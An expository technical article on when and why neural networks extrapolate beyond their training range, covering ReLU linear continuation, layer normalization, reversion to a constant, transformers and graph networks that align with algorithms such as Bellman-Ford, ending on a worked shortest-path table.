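# Structural assumptions under which neural networks extrapolate beyond their training range

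## What it means to predict outside the training range

In machine learning, extrapolation is prediction on inputs that the training data could not have contained. It matters because people can label easy problems reliably but often cannot label hard ones at all, so a model meant for hard problems may have only easy ones to learn from, and its predictions on the hard ones may be wrong.

The *support* of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce, and the training range is the support of the training distribution. An input can be new and still lie inside the range. If a network trains on random sums of two three-digit numbers, 417 + 268 is inside the range even if it was never sampled, while any sum of two five-digit numbers is outside. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) calls test data *out of distribution* whenever their distribution differs from the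 training distribution, and *out of support*, the extreme case, when some of them come from a region that had probability zero in training. If labels exist only for easy problems, hard problems are out of support.

To measure success there, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, define an *extrapolation error*. Let $g$ be the target function, $f$ the trained model, $\mathcal{D}$ the training support and $\mathcal{X}$ the larger domain one cares about. Pick a distribution $\mathcal{P}$ over the inputs that are in $\mathcal{X}$ but not in $\mathcal{D}$, and a loss $\ell$ that scores a prediction against the truth. The extrapolation error is then the average loss

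$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{P}}\,[\ell(f(x), g(x))].$$

The choice of $\mathcal{P}$ matters because the same model can predict well just outside its training range and very poorly further out.

Reweighting, the usual mathematical tool for a mismatch between training and test data, fails outside the training range. It expresses the test error as an average over the training distribution, with each input weighted by the density ratio, $p_{\text{test}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$. If that ratio never exceeds some number $\kappa$, the test error is at most $\kappa$ times the training error. For example, if geometry makes up 1% of the training problems and 20% of the test problems, and nothing changes within each topic, the ratio is 20 on geometry and lower elsewhere, so a model with a training error of 0.5% has a test error of at most 10%. If the training set contains no geometry, the ratio becomes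 infinite and the bound no longer limits the test error. There are no geometry examples to give more weight, so any guarantee has to come from something other than reweighting.

A network's predictions outside the training range depend on its architecture and training. Much of the theory concerns *ReLU networks*, feedforward networks whose units output $\max(0, z)$. Such a network is piecewise linear, and it soon becomes linear along any direction leading away from the data. The cleanest proofs hold in the *neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime*, where the network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights at a particular scale, and is trained by gradient descent in infinitesimally small steps. In that limit, training is equivalent to kernel regression, in which the prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples, and the architecture fixes the similarity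 function in advance. This equivalence gives an explicit formula for the trained network, which makes it possible to analyze. Real networks are finite and take finite steps, so a theorem about the regime needs to be accompanied by experiments.

The other architecture that matters here is the *graph neural network* (GNN), which works on a set of nodes joined by edges. In each round $k$, every node $u$ gets a new vector of numbers from its neighbors $\mathcal{N}(u)$:

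$$h_u^{(k)} = \sum_{v \in \mathcal{N}(u)} \text{MLP}^{(k)}\left(h_u^{(k-1)}, h_v^{(k-1)}, w_{(v,u)}\right),$$

where $w_{(v,u)}$ describes the edge and MLP stands for a small feedforward network that all the nodes share. The sum is the *aggregation*. A maximum or minimum can take its place, and that choice turns out to matter far more outside the training range than inside it.

### Why more data from inside the range does not settle the matter

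Any function learned from a limited range has alternatives that match it within that range and differ from it outside. In the case of addition, "return the sum" and "return the sum if both numbers have at most three digits, otherwise return zero" both fit every three-digit example, so more three-digit examples cannot rule out either one. Human-written labels raise a less contrived version of the problem. "The correct answer" and "the answer a competent labeler would give" are the same on problems easy enough to label reliably, but can differ on harder ones.

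Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, extend the point to rivals that differ a little inside the range too. They call two functions $P_1$ and $P_2$ *observationally equivalent* on a training window, to within a gap $\varepsilon$, if the root-mean-square difference between them over the training distribution is at most $\varepsilon$. Now suppose that $n$ inputs come from the window, and that their labels come from one of the two functions plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The task is to work out which function it was. Whatever procedure one uses, its success rate, in the less favorable of the two cases, is at most

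$$\Phi(t/2), \qquad t = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{\sigma},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

For fixed inputs, the $n$ labels form one point in $n$-dimensional space, and noise scatters that point around one of two centers, the values of $P_1$ or the values of $P_2$ at those inputs. The centers lie roughly $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$ apart. No procedure beats choosing the nearer center, which fails when noise moves the point more than halfway toward the other one. This gives $\Phi$ of half the distance divided by $\sigma$. The bound also applies to training loss, held-out loss and cross-validation (repeatedly setting aside part of the training data to score a model on), because they all use the same labels from the same window.

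With 200 examples, noise of 0.5 and a gap of 0.071, $t$ is about 2.0 and the bound is $\Phi(1.0) \approx 0.84$, so even the best possible procedure can pick the wrong function about one time in six. With 2,000 examples the bound rises above 0.999, so more data from the window separates these two particular candidates. But if the gap is ten times smaller, the same odds require a hundred times as much data, and there is always a rival with a smaller gap. When the gap is exactly zero, as with the two addition rules, the bound is 1/2 at every sample size. However close two functions are inside the window, they can differ by any amount outside it.

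This differs from the better-known No Free Lunch theorems, under which no learning algorithm beats any other on unseen inputs if every possible labeling is equally likely. Those theorems no longer apply if the target is assumed to be smooth, but smoothness does not determine the target outside the training range, because two smooth functions can agree within that range and differ beyond it.

### A sine wave and its polynomial double

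The standard illustration in Aguilar and colleagues compares $\sin(x)$ with its degree-9 Taylor polynomial, $x - x^3/3! + x^5/5! - x^7/7! + x^9/9!$. Between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, the root-mean-square gap between them is 0.0016, about 0.2% of the size of the sine. With 200 examples and noise of 0.5, the bound above comes to 0.51. Outside that window the two functions diverge, and at $3\pi$ the sine is zero while the polynomial is close to 800.

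The experiment used a feedforward network with five hidden layers of 256 tanh units. It was trained on $\sin(x)$ at 128 noise-free points in the window, then tested from $\pi$ to $3\pi$. One copy received $x$ as input, and another with the same architecture received the pair $(\sin x, \cos x)$. Inside the window, both had an average error of 0.3% relative to the average size of the target. Outside it, the error was 155.9% for the copy given $x$ and still 0.3% for the copy given the pair. Always predicting zero would give an error of 100% on this measure, so the copy given $x$ did worse than that outside the window.

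The second network had a great deal of help, since one of its two inputs *is* the answer. The pair $(\sin x, \cos x)$ is also a point on a circle, and the training window already goes all the way round. Every test input therefore lands on a point that training has covered, even though its $x$ is out of support. This representation assumes that the target repeats, which can be wrong. If the polynomial had been the true function, the same predictions would have had an error of 99.8%.

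The raw network failed because its training favored neither continuation. When it learned from the polynomial's values instead of the sine's, its predictions outside the window were again about 154% off the sine and about 100% off the polynomial. This experiment does not demonstrate the bound, which is uninformative here because there was no noise. In principle, 128 exact labels do distinguish the sine from the polynomial, since the two differ by about 0.007 at the edge of the window.

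Aguilar and colleagues used cross-validation to choose among four representations, fitting linear regression on each set of features to noisy sine data from $-\pi$ to $0$. It chose the sine-and-cosine features in 244 of 300 trials and a polynomial in the other 56. Scoring the candidates on data from just beyond the training window picked the sine-and-cosine features every time, but the extra data covered a stretch as wide as the window itself. When the stretch was 0.04 wide, slightly over 1% of the window, accuracy was at best 72%, below cross-validation's 81%. The method also needs correct labels from outside the training range, so it may be useful to someone who can label problems slightly harder than those in the training set.

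Periodic targets give a stronger reason to distrust fit inside the training range as a guide to error outside it. On a two-dimensional periodic target, features whose frequency was 10% too low had a smaller error than the exact features inside the range (0.004 against 0.008), but an error over thirty times larger outside it (0.258 against 0.008).

### Representation, model class and coverage

The right features are not sufficient either. Aguilar and colleagues name three requirements, all of which have to hold:

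- The representation of inputs and outputs must match the process that generates the data.
- The model class must be able to express the target in that representation.
- The training data must cover the space of represented inputs well enough to pin the model down.

Their test on real planets illustrates the first two requirements. Kepler's third law gives a planet's orbital period from the size of its orbit and the mass of its star, and it becomes a linear equation after taking logarithms. The training set was 1,881 planets with orbits smaller than half the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and the test set was 481 planets further out. A neural network on the raw quantities had an error of 79.0% on the far planets. Linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.8% and recovered exponents of 1.493 and −0.493, where the theory has 1.5 and −0.5. But a neural network on the same logarithms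 still had an error of 60.9%, although its error on the near planets (4.4%) was almost the same as the regression's (4.2%). The network could express a straight line, but its training didn't single one out. The second requirement must therefore include that the model class favors the right continuation among all those that fit. Taking logarithms, unlike wrapping the inputs onto a circle, leaves the far planets outside the training range, so the model still has to extrapolate.

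Coverage can require many examples. For a periodic target in four dimensions, with exact features and every dimension interacting with every other, a model fitted to 256 examples explained about two thirds of the variance outside the training window, and one fitted to 625 explained 99%. In six dimensions, 4,096 examples gave about 70% and 15,625 gave 99%. The number of examples needed grows exponentially, as roughly four to five raised to the number of dimensions.

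Using the exact features for only some input dimensions can produce larger errors than using no special features. On another four-dimensional target that multiplied its inputs together, using the exact features for one, two or three of the dimensions gave errors between 0.50 and 0.60, compared with 0.35 for no special features.

### An interval in place of a prediction

These assumptions are all strong enough to pick out a single continuation. A weaker assumption only limits the values the target can take outside the training range. For example, *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2026) assumes that the target's slope in every direction stays between the lowest and highest values it takes inside the range. The same condition can apply to the second or any higher derivative.

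With one input the consequence is easy to derive. Let $m$ and $M$ be the smallest and largest slopes inside the range. For a new point $x$ to the right of a known point $x_0$,

$$f(x_0) + m\,(x - x_0) \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; f(x_0) + M\,(x - x_0).$$

Every known point gives such an interval, and the true value must lie in all of them, so the tightest bounds are the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound. These two bounds both equal the function inside the range and generally move apart with distance outside it. If the assumption limits a higher derivative instead of the first, Taylor expansions replace the straight lines, and their last term uses the largest derivative the assumption allows.

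The slope of the sine on $[-\pi, \pi]$ runs from −1 to 1, so at a distance $h$ past the right edge the bounds are $-h$ and $h$. The interval is −0.5 to 0.5 half a unit out and about −6.3 to 6.3 at $3\pi$. Applying the condition to the second derivative gives bounds of $-h - h^2/2$ and $-h + h^2/2$. Half a unit out, this interval is −0.625 to −0.375, around a true value of −0.479. At $3\pi$ it is much wider than the first, about −26 to 13. Neither interval is much use that far out, since the sine always stays between −1 and 1, but both still rule out the polynomial, whose slope grows rapidly past the edge. A limit on the derivatives *outside* the window can therefore separate the two functions, which smoothness inside it cannot do.

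The midpoint of the interval is the safest single prediction. Pfister and Bühlmann prove that it minimizes the worst-case expected squared error over everything the assumption allows. For the sine, under the slope condition, the midpoint is zero everywhere to the right of the window, which is a better prediction than the raw network's.

Pfister and Bühlmann also tried the method on two real datasets, predicting the leaf mass of trees from crown area and the age of abalone from shell measurements. They sorted each dataset by one input (crown area or shell length), cut it into eight blocks, and held out each block in turn. Standard 80% prediction intervals contained the true value too rarely on some of the held-out blocks. The adjusted intervals avoided this but were somewhat too wide. These results are encouraging, but the test was fairly easy, since six of the eight blocks have training data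 on both sides and only the two at the ends test prediction beyond the training range. The assumption cannot be checked from the training data, as Pfister and Bühlmann acknowledge, and they hold that any mathematical guarantee for extrapolation must rest on some condition of that kind.

The more the slope varied in training, the wider the interval. A target that was steep in one place and flat in another could take a wide range of values outside the training range. If the slope was the same everywhere, $m$ equals $M$, the two bounds coincide at any distance, and the assumption allows only a continuation of the straight line.

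## How ordinary networks continue beyond their data

A ReLU network also continues in a straight line, whether or not its target had a constant slope. Xu and colleagues proved this for two-layer networks in the NTK regime, and in their experiments on ordinary networks the line usually began at the edge of the training data. Networks with other kinds of units, or with a normalization step, continue differently. In each case the architecture largely determines the form of the continuation, and the predictions are right only if the target has that form.

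### Straight lines along every ray

Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues concerns rays from the origin. Fix a direction $v$ of length one, go out a distance $t$, and then move a further distance $h$ the same way. For any training set and any direction there is a number $\beta_v$ such that

$$\left|\frac{f((t+h)v) - f(tv)}{h} - \beta_v\right| = O\left(\frac{1}{t}\right).$$

The fraction is the network's average slope over the added distance. The slope can differ between directions, but along any one direction it approaches a constant, and going ten times further out cuts the bound on its error to a tenth.

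Even without Theorem 1, any ReLU network of finite size must eventually become linear along a ray, because it has finitely many linear pieces. That fact is of little use, since the last piece could begin anywhere. A large enough network could follow $x^2$ closely up to $x = 1000$ and only then straighten out. The finite-pieces argument also doesn't cover infinitely wide networks, which can have infinitely many pieces. Theorem 1 does cover them and gives a rate, but the constants in that rate depend on the data and the direction, so experiments are needed to find how soon the line begins in practice.

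The proof starts from the form of a trained network in the NTK regime, $f(x) = \phi(x) \cdot \beta$. Here $\phi(x)$ is an infinitely long list of fixed features, and $\beta$ is the weight vector with the smallest norm that fits the training data. In a two-layer ReLU network, each random direction $w$ contributes the features $x$ and $w \cdot x$, both multiplied by a switch that is 1 when $w \cdot x \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. (The input includes an extra coordinate fixed at 1, which acts as the bias.) As long as no switch changes, every feature, and therefore the network, is linear in $x$.

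A switch depends only on the direction of the input, not its size. At distance $t$ the input, with its bias coordinate, is $(tv, 1)$, which points the same way as $(v, 1/t)$. As $t$ grows, this direction turns toward $(v, 0)$, and the remaining angle is $\arctan(1/t)$, or roughly $1/t$. Only the switches whose boundary lies inside that angle have yet to flip. Their share is about $1/(\pi t)$, which is 3% at $t = 10$ and 0.3% at $t = 100$. Between $t$ and $t + h$, the share that flips is of order $h/(t(t+h))$. The features behind those switches have size about $t + h$, so dividing their effect by $h$ gives a change in slope of order $1/t$.

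Suppose, as an idealized example, that a network fits $x^2$ perfectly on $[-1, 1]$ and then keeps the slope it had at the right edge, which is 2. Beyond that edge it predicts $2x - 1$, so its error is $(x-1)^2$. At $x = 3$ it predicts 5 instead of 9, an error of 44%, and at $x = 10$ it predicts 19 instead of 100, an error of 81%. The percentage error approaches 100% as $x$ grows. A real network's slope would probably not be exactly 2, but with any fixed slope the error would still grow without limit. A different assumption would give the right continuation from the same data. The second derivative of $x^2$ is 2 throughout the range, so the condition of Pfister and Bühlmann, applied to the second derivative, leaves $x^2$ as the only possibility.

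Xu and colleagues tested how soon real networks' predictions become linear outside the training range. They trained networks with two or four layers and 64 to 512 units per layer on several nonlinear targets, in over 2,000 combinations of data and settings. For each combination, they picked 5,000 random directions, took about 100 predictions along each direction from the edge of the training range outward, and fitted a straight line to them. In more than 96% of cases, the line had an $R^2$ (the share of the variation it explains) above 0.99. A straight line fitted to $x^2$ between 1 and 11 has an $R^2$ of about 0.96, so this threshold is less strict than it sounds. Still, the predictions were clearly straighter than a parabola, and they were straight from the edge of the data onward.

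The networks therefore failed on the curved targets. The training inputs came from cubes extending 0.5 or 1 from the origin along each axis, or from spheres of those radii, and the test inputs reached as far as 10. Over that distance, a quadratic target steepens, a sum of square roots flattens, and a sum of cosines keeps oscillating. The networks failed on the cosines even though the training cube contained one or two full periods of each. For the square root, a straight continuation from $x = 1$ with the correct slope of 1/2 reaches 5.5 at $x = 10$, where the true value is 3.2.

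The sum of absolute values, $|x_1| + \dots + |x_d|$, is an exception. It is straight along every ray from the origin, although it isn't linear overall because it has a crease wherever a coordinate changes sign. Theorem 1 therefore allows a ReLU network to continue it correctly, and some of the networks did, while others with different training settings did not. The function must be straight along each ray for the network to succeed, but the network must also learn the right slope on every ray.

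### When the straight line is the right one

Lemma 1 of Xu and colleagues gives a sufficient condition for a network to extrapolate a linear target exactly. Let the target be $g(x) = \beta_g \cdot x$ in $d$ dimensions. If the training inputs include $d$ mutually perpendicular vectors and their negatives, a two-layer ReLU network trained on them in the NTK regime equals the target everywhere.

Linear regression needs only half of those $2d$ examples because it is less flexible than a ReLU network. In one dimension, if the target is $3x$ and the only example is at $x = 1$, linear regression finds the slope 3 and applies it to all inputs. A ReLU network without biases has some units that switch on for positive inputs and others for negative inputs, and the example trains only the first group. The network therefore predicts $3x$ for positive $x$ and 0 for negative $x$. Adding a second example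 at $x = -1$ corrects the predictions for negative $x$.

The same repair works in any number of dimensions. Xu and colleagues prove the lemma by solving for the shortest weight vector, but a quicker argument uses the identity $\max(0, z) - \max(0, -z) = z$. When the training inputs come in pairs $x_i$ and $-x_i$ with opposite labels, symmetry gives each pair's two inputs opposite weights in the kernel regression. Together, they contribute to the prediction at $x$ in proportion to the similarity of $x$ to $x_i$ minus its similarity to $-x_i$. For the kernel of a two-layer ReLU network without biases, the curved parts of these similarities cancel, and the difference is proportional to $x \cdot x_i$. The trained network is therefore a linear function, and only one linear function fits $d$ independent examples. Xu and colleagues also ran the kernel regression on 100 randomly rotated training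 sets of this kind, and the test error was zero up to rounding.

Training data isn't chosen this carefully in practice, so Theorem 2 replaces the special examples with a condition on the training distribution. Its support must contain a connected set that includes a positive multiple of every nonzero vector, such as a cube or a sphere around the origin. The data can all lie close to the origin, as long as they surround it. As the number of examples grows, the sample comes arbitrarily close to containing a set like the one in Lemma 1, and the network's prediction at each point converges in probability to the target.

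To test the condition, Xu and colleagues trained ordinary finite networks on 10,000 examples of linear targets in up to 32 dimensions. The training inputs reached 5 or 10 from the origin along each axis, and the test inputs reached 20 or 50. When the training inputs surrounded the origin, the errors were small across many training settings. Xu and colleagues then removed directions from the training data but not from the test data, either by fixing the first coordinate at 0.1 or by keeping 1, 16 or all 32 coordinates positive, or negative. The errors became much larger, and many networks no longer extrapolated well.

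Keeping one coordinate positive removes half of all directions, and keeping 16 positive leaves one direction in 65,536. Linear regression would have recovered the target from positive-only data, since the examples still determine every coefficient. The ReLU network failed on the same data because it can fit a different slope on each side of every crease. Subtracting the mean from the inputs would center positive-only data on the origin, but the target would then need a constant term, which the theorem doesn't include. Subtracting the mean would not help with the coordinate held at 0.1, because that coordinate never varies.

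Missing directions also occur in ordinary datasets. Xu and colleagues give the example of an image collection where camels appear only in deserts, so some combinations of features never occur. They suggest that these missing combinations are one reason spurious correlations harm predictions on new data. Learning from photographs is far from fitting a linear target in the NTK regime, so the theorem is only an analogy here.

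Linear targets matter because a larger system can be nonlinear even when each of its learned parts has only a linear step to learn. Xu and colleagues use this to explain the success of some graph neural networks.

### Units other than ReLU

The straight line comes from the ReLU function, which is straight on both sides of zero. Xu and colleagues also tried networks whose units compute a hyperbolic tangent (tanh), a square or a cosine. Networks generally extrapolated well when their units resembled the target function. For example, tanh networks continued tanh targets but not others. Each type of unit also had its own difficulty.

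Quadratic units worked on quadratic targets in a two-layer network but not in a four-layer one. Each layer of these units doubles the degree of the polynomial, so a two-layer network, which has one such layer, is a polynomial of degree 2, while a four-layer network, which has three, can reach degree 8. The deeper network did worse because it could express these higher-degree terms, which can be too small to notice inside the training range but dominate further out.

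Cosine units were hard to train. Xu and colleagues used them only on cosine targets in one or two dimensions, and they left out networks that failed to fit the training data. The good results for cosine units therefore apply to networks that had already fit the training data reasonably well.

The tanh success was a fairly easy one. The training inputs ran from −100 to 100 and the test inputs from −200 to 200, but tanh is within half a percent of its final value by $x = 3$, so the network had to continue a function that was already flat over about 97% of the training range. Xu and colleagues report that a sufficiently wide training range was necessary.

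Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) prove in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* that the output of a network with one input and tanh or sigmoid units (a sigmoid is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1) approaches a constant exponentially fast on either side of its training interval. Every unit in the first layer levels off once its input is large, so the later layers then receive almost the same numbers whatever $x$ is. The speed depends on the weights, and the output of a network with small first-layer weights may keep changing well past the edge of its data. But no such network, including the tanh network in the sine experiment, can follow a wave indefinitely.

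Dakhmouche and Gorji also trained small sigmoid networks on four targets and measured the mean squared error outside the training range. It was 0.0018 for tanh, 0.218 for a quadratic, 1.172 for a sine and 1.592 for a more complicated periodic function. Always predicting zero gives an error of 0.5 on a sine over full periods. Using a weighted sum of subnetworks with different depths cut the error on the sine to 0.082 and on the quadratic to 0.149, but raised it on tanh to 0.0076. The improvement on the sine can only last over a limited range, because a sum of sigmoid networks also flattens out eventually, by the same argument.

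### Layer normalization keeps predictions bounded

Many networks use layer normalization, which removes the straight-line growth. It takes the outputs of one layer for a single input, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If three units output 3, 1 and 2, the normalized values are about 1.22, −1.22 and 0. Outputs of 300, 100 and 200 give the same values. Multiplying all of a layer's outputs by a large number therefore has no effect on anything after the normalization.

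*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) analyzes infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained to convergence, using the average prediction over random initializations. Without normalization, for some training sets, this average grows without limit as the input moves away from the data. With a single layer normalization anywhere in the network, the average has a finite bound over all possible inputs, for every finite training set.

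The reason is visible in the formula from the proof of Theorem 1. Since $f(x) = \phi(x) \cdot \beta$, the prediction cannot exceed the product of two lengths:

$$|f(x)| \le \|\phi(x)\| \, \|\beta\|.$$

After training, $\beta$ is fixed and has finite length. In a plain ReLU network, the length of the feature vector $\phi(x)$ grows in proportion to the input, so its product with $\beta$ grows too. Ziomek and colleagues prove that a single layer normalization bounds the length of $\phi(x)$. The resulting bound on the prediction is larger when the labels are larger, there are more examples, or some training inputs are nearly redundant. It covers the worst case and may be very loose for a typical dataset.

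When the normalization comes directly after the first linear layer, one can say more. Ziomek and colleagues show that the kernel then depends on two inputs $x$ and $x'$ only through

$$S(x, x') = \frac{x \cdot x'/n + \sigma^2}{\sqrt{(\|x\|^2/n + \sigma^2)(\|x'\|^2/n + \sigma^2)}},$$

where $n$ is the number of input coordinates and $\sigma$ sets the scale of the biases. This is nearly the cosine of the angle between the inputs. As $x$ moves out along a ray, its similarity to each training example tends to a fixed value, and therefore so does the prediction. The network levels off along every ray, possibly at a different height on each, where the plain ReLU network would settle to a slope.

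The bound holds for the solution that gradient descent reaches from a random start in the infinitely wide limit. Layer normalization alone does not guarantee it. Ziomek and colleagues also show that for some networks with layer normalization, no single bound covers every setting of the weights that fits the training data as well as possible.

Ziomek and colleagues first trained networks with two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units on one-dimensional sine, linear and quadratic data. Without normalization, the predictions continued the trend at the edge of the data, but they soon leveled off when normalization was added, and its position in the network made little difference. Normalization made the predictions worse for the linear data, where continuing the trend was correct. Ziomek and colleagues note that a bounded prediction need not be correct.

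The normalized networks extrapolated better than the plain network on real data. One task was to predict a measure of structural deviation for proteins from nine physical and chemical features. The training set contained only proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square angstroms, and the main test used larger ones. On these larger proteins, networks with layer normalization had an $R^2$ of 0.50, against 0.31 for the plain network. On held-out proteins within the training size range, the normalized networks had an $R^2$ of 0.59 to 0.60, and the plain network had 0.58. The plain network made more extreme predictions on the large proteins, and its errors grew faster with size.

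Bounded predictions can't be the whole explanation for this. XGBoost, a third method in the comparison, also gives bounded predictions, because it adds up many decision trees that can each only output one of a fixed set of values. Yet it scored 0.27 on the large proteins, slightly below the plain network. The heights at which the normalized networks leveled off must also have suited this dataset.

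In the other real task, the networks estimated people's ages from photographs. They were trained on faces with four of the dataset's five ethnicity labels and tested on faces with the fifth, "Others". Normalization before the first hidden layer gave an $R^2$ of 0.47 on the new group and 0.68 on the four training groups, and every normalized version beat the plain network on the new group. This is weaker evidence about extrapolation, because the new group's faces may well fall within the range of image features in the training data.

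### Reversion to a constant

A network can also revert to a constant without any normalization. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) reported in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that the outputs of image classifiers and similar networks often moved toward one particular constant as the inputs became less like the training data. They called this constant the *optimal constant solution*, the best single prediction one can make without seeing the input. It is the average training label for squared-error loss, and the frequency of each class in the training data for a classifier trained in the usual way.

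They compared networks on eight datasets, with shifts such as blurred faces, drawings in place of photographs, and skin images from patients in other countries. To measure the size of a shift, they trained a simple model to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. The more easily it could do this, the closer the networks' predictions generally were to the optimal constant.

This does not contradict Theorem 1, which describes inputs that grow along a ray, because a rotated digit is no larger than an upright one. Kang and colleagues traced the effect to the inner layers. After training, each layer responds mainly to the few directions that the training inputs produce. Unfamiliar inputs have less of their length along those directions, so their signal weakens from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output. When Kang and colleagues set the signal in a late layer to zero, so that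 only the biases determined the output, the result was close to the optimal constant. They found similar patterns in small image networks with no normalization, with batch normalization (which rescales across a batch of examples) and with layer normalization.

Their theory covers part of this mechanism, for deep ReLU networks without biases in the inner layers. Gradient descent favors weight matrices that respond to very few directions, and an input that misses those directions at any layer produces a small output. Whether unfamiliar inputs miss them has to be tested, and Kang and colleagues found cases where they don't. Images altered to fool a digit classifier produced a stronger signal than normal images and moved the predictions away from the constant. A network that estimated age from faces reverted to the constant when the images were blurred, but predicted higher ages when they contained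 scattered noisy pixels. Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

A network that gives nearly the same answer to every unfamiliar input will be wrong on most of them, but a suitable loss can make that answer a safe one. Kang and colleagues tested this on a task with ten image classes, where a correct label earned 1 point, a wrong label lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. For a network trained to predict the reward of each choice, the optimal constant is −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining. As the images became noisier, this network abstained more often. A standard classifier, whose optimal constant includes no option to abstain, kept assigning labels. The method is useful when a model should recognize that a problem is beyond it, but it does not help the model solve the problem.

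### What carries over to transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain layer normalization or a close variant in every block. A final normalization usually comes just before the output layer, and this alone limits the output of a trained model. With 4,096 units, the normalized vector has a length of at most 64, apart from a learned rescaling. Each output is the product of that vector with fixed weights, so it stays bounded for any input. The unlimited straight-line growth in Theorem 1 therefore does not describe a transformer as a whole.

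The theorem of Ziomek and colleagues is harder to apply to language models. They extend it to other common activation functions and to a wide class of architectures that can include attention (the operation by which a transformer combines information across positions), provided the network begins with a linear layer followed by layer normalization. Many language models do not fit that description exactly, because a skip connection carries the original values around the first normalization. The theorem also assumes infinite width and a squared-error loss, and the main experiments used fully connected layers.

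Even where normalization does bound a language model's outputs, it bounds only the scores the model gives to each possible next token (a word, part of a word, or digit). The model can still write a number of any size one digit at a time. Whether it adds two long numbers correctly depends on choosing the right digit at every step, which a limit on the scores does not affect.

There is little evidence on whether transformers revert to a constant. Kang and colleagues tested only one, a small language model called DistilBERT, on Amazon reviews from new users. To make the shift larger, they kept only the reviews that the model had misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, and a less confident prediction is usually closer to the class frequencies, so this selection probably produced some of the reversion by itself.

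Normalization also changes how an input can be far from the training data. The feedforward part of a transformer block usually receives a normalized vector, whose length hardly varies, so it rarely receives inputs much larger than those in training. It can still receive vectors that point in new directions, when the model's input contains a combination of features absent from the training data. For these parts of a transformer, Theorem 2, which concerns missing directions, is probably a better guide to failure than Theorem 1, which concerns long rays.

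## Building the nonlinear steps into a graph network

A ReLU network can extrapolate a linear function correctly, but few interesting problems are linear. Many algorithms, however, alternate between a linear step, such as adding two numbers, and a simple nonlinear one, such as taking the smallest of several results. If the architecture already performs the nonlinear step, the learned parts only have to be linear, and the whole system may be right far outside its training range. Most of the evidence for this idea comes from graph neural networks.

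### Algorithmic alignment

The idea grew out of an attempt to explain why some networks need less data than others. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, compared architectures that can all represent the same functions but learn them with very different success. They treat a network as a fixed arrangement of $n$ learnable *modules*, such as the small feedforward networks inside a GNN. Suppose there are functions $f_1, \dots, f_n$ such that putting each $f_i$ in place of module $i$ makes the network compute the target. Let $C(f_i, \epsilon, \delta)$ be the number of examples the module needs to get within $\epsilon$ of $f_i$ on more than a share $1 - \delta$ of new inputs from the training distribution. The network *algorithmically aligns* with the target, with value $M$, if

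$$n \cdot \max_i C(f_i, \epsilon, \delta) \le M.$$

A small $M$ means that a few modules, each with an easy function to learn, are enough. For example, to compute the sum of squared differences between all pairs of $\ell$ objects, a GNN only needs a module that learns the squared difference between two objects, which it reuses for every pair. A plain feedforward network has to learn the whole double loop, and its bound on the number of examples is larger by a factor of order $\ell^2$.

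The theorem connecting alignment to learning assumes that the modules are trained in sequence, each with correct intermediate results as labels. Such labels are rarely available, but Xu, Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained whole networks on final answers only. In one task, the network had to find the difference in value between the most and least valuable treasures in a set. A feedforward network reached 9% test accuracy. Deep Sets, an architecture that transforms each object separately, adds the results and transforms the total, reached 96%. When the treasures were sorted by value, the feedforward network had perfect accuracy, because it only had to subtract the first value from the last. On a task that required comparing pairs of treasures, Deep Sets fell to 21%, while GNNs scored above 90%.

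All of this concerns accuracy inside the training distribution, where a module can learn a curved function as long as the function is easy to learn. Outside that distribution, a ReLU module continues in a straight line, which will usually be wrong for a curved function.

### The linear version

Xu and colleagues therefore tightened the condition to require that the function each module has to learn be *linear*. Suppose a network computes the target $f$ when its $m$ modules are replaced by linear functions $g_1, \dots, g_m$. Their *linear algorithmic alignment* hypothesis is that, for any tolerance $\epsilon$, there is then a training set entirely within the training range from which gradient descent learns a function within $\epsilon$ of $f$ on the larger domain.

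This does not follow from Theorem 2, the result on linear targets. That theorem assumes correct labels for the network's own output, but in a GNN only the final answer has a label, and each module learns from it indirectly, through the aggregation. The theorem also needs training inputs in every direction, which is impossible for quantities that are never negative, such as road lengths. The hypothesis is only that a suitable training set exists, and it gives no way to find one. There is now a guarantee for trained networks on shortest paths, but Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026) write in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* that it is still unclear in general when networks that learn algorithms provably generalize beyond the training distribution.

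### Shortest paths in two rounds

The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds the distance from a source to every node of a graph by repeating one update:

$$d[k][u] = \min_{v \in \mathcal{N}(u)} \left( d[k-1][v] + w(v,u) \right).$$

Here $w(v,u)$ is the weight, or length, of the edge from $v$ to $u$. If every node counts as its own neighbor at distance zero, $d[k][u]$ is the length of the shortest route to $u$ that uses at most $k$ edges. A GNN that aggregates with a minimum has the update

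$$h_u^{(k)} = \min_{v \in \mathcal{N}(u)} \text{MLP}^{(k)}\left(h_u^{(k-1)}, h_v^{(k-1)}, w(v,u)\right).$$

The two are identical if the MLP returns $h_v^{(k-1)} + w(v,u)$. The architecture already visits every neighbor, takes the minimum and repeats, so the MLP only has to learn the addition.

The example graph has four nodes, S, A, B and C, with S as the source. The edges are S–A with weight 1, S–B with 4, A–B with 2, A–C with 5 and B–C with 4. An infinite distance marks a node that the algorithm has not reached yet (a network would use a very large number instead).

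| Node | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 2, weights × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | ∞ | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| B | ∞ | 4 | 3 | 300 |
| C | ∞ | ∞ | 6 | 600 |

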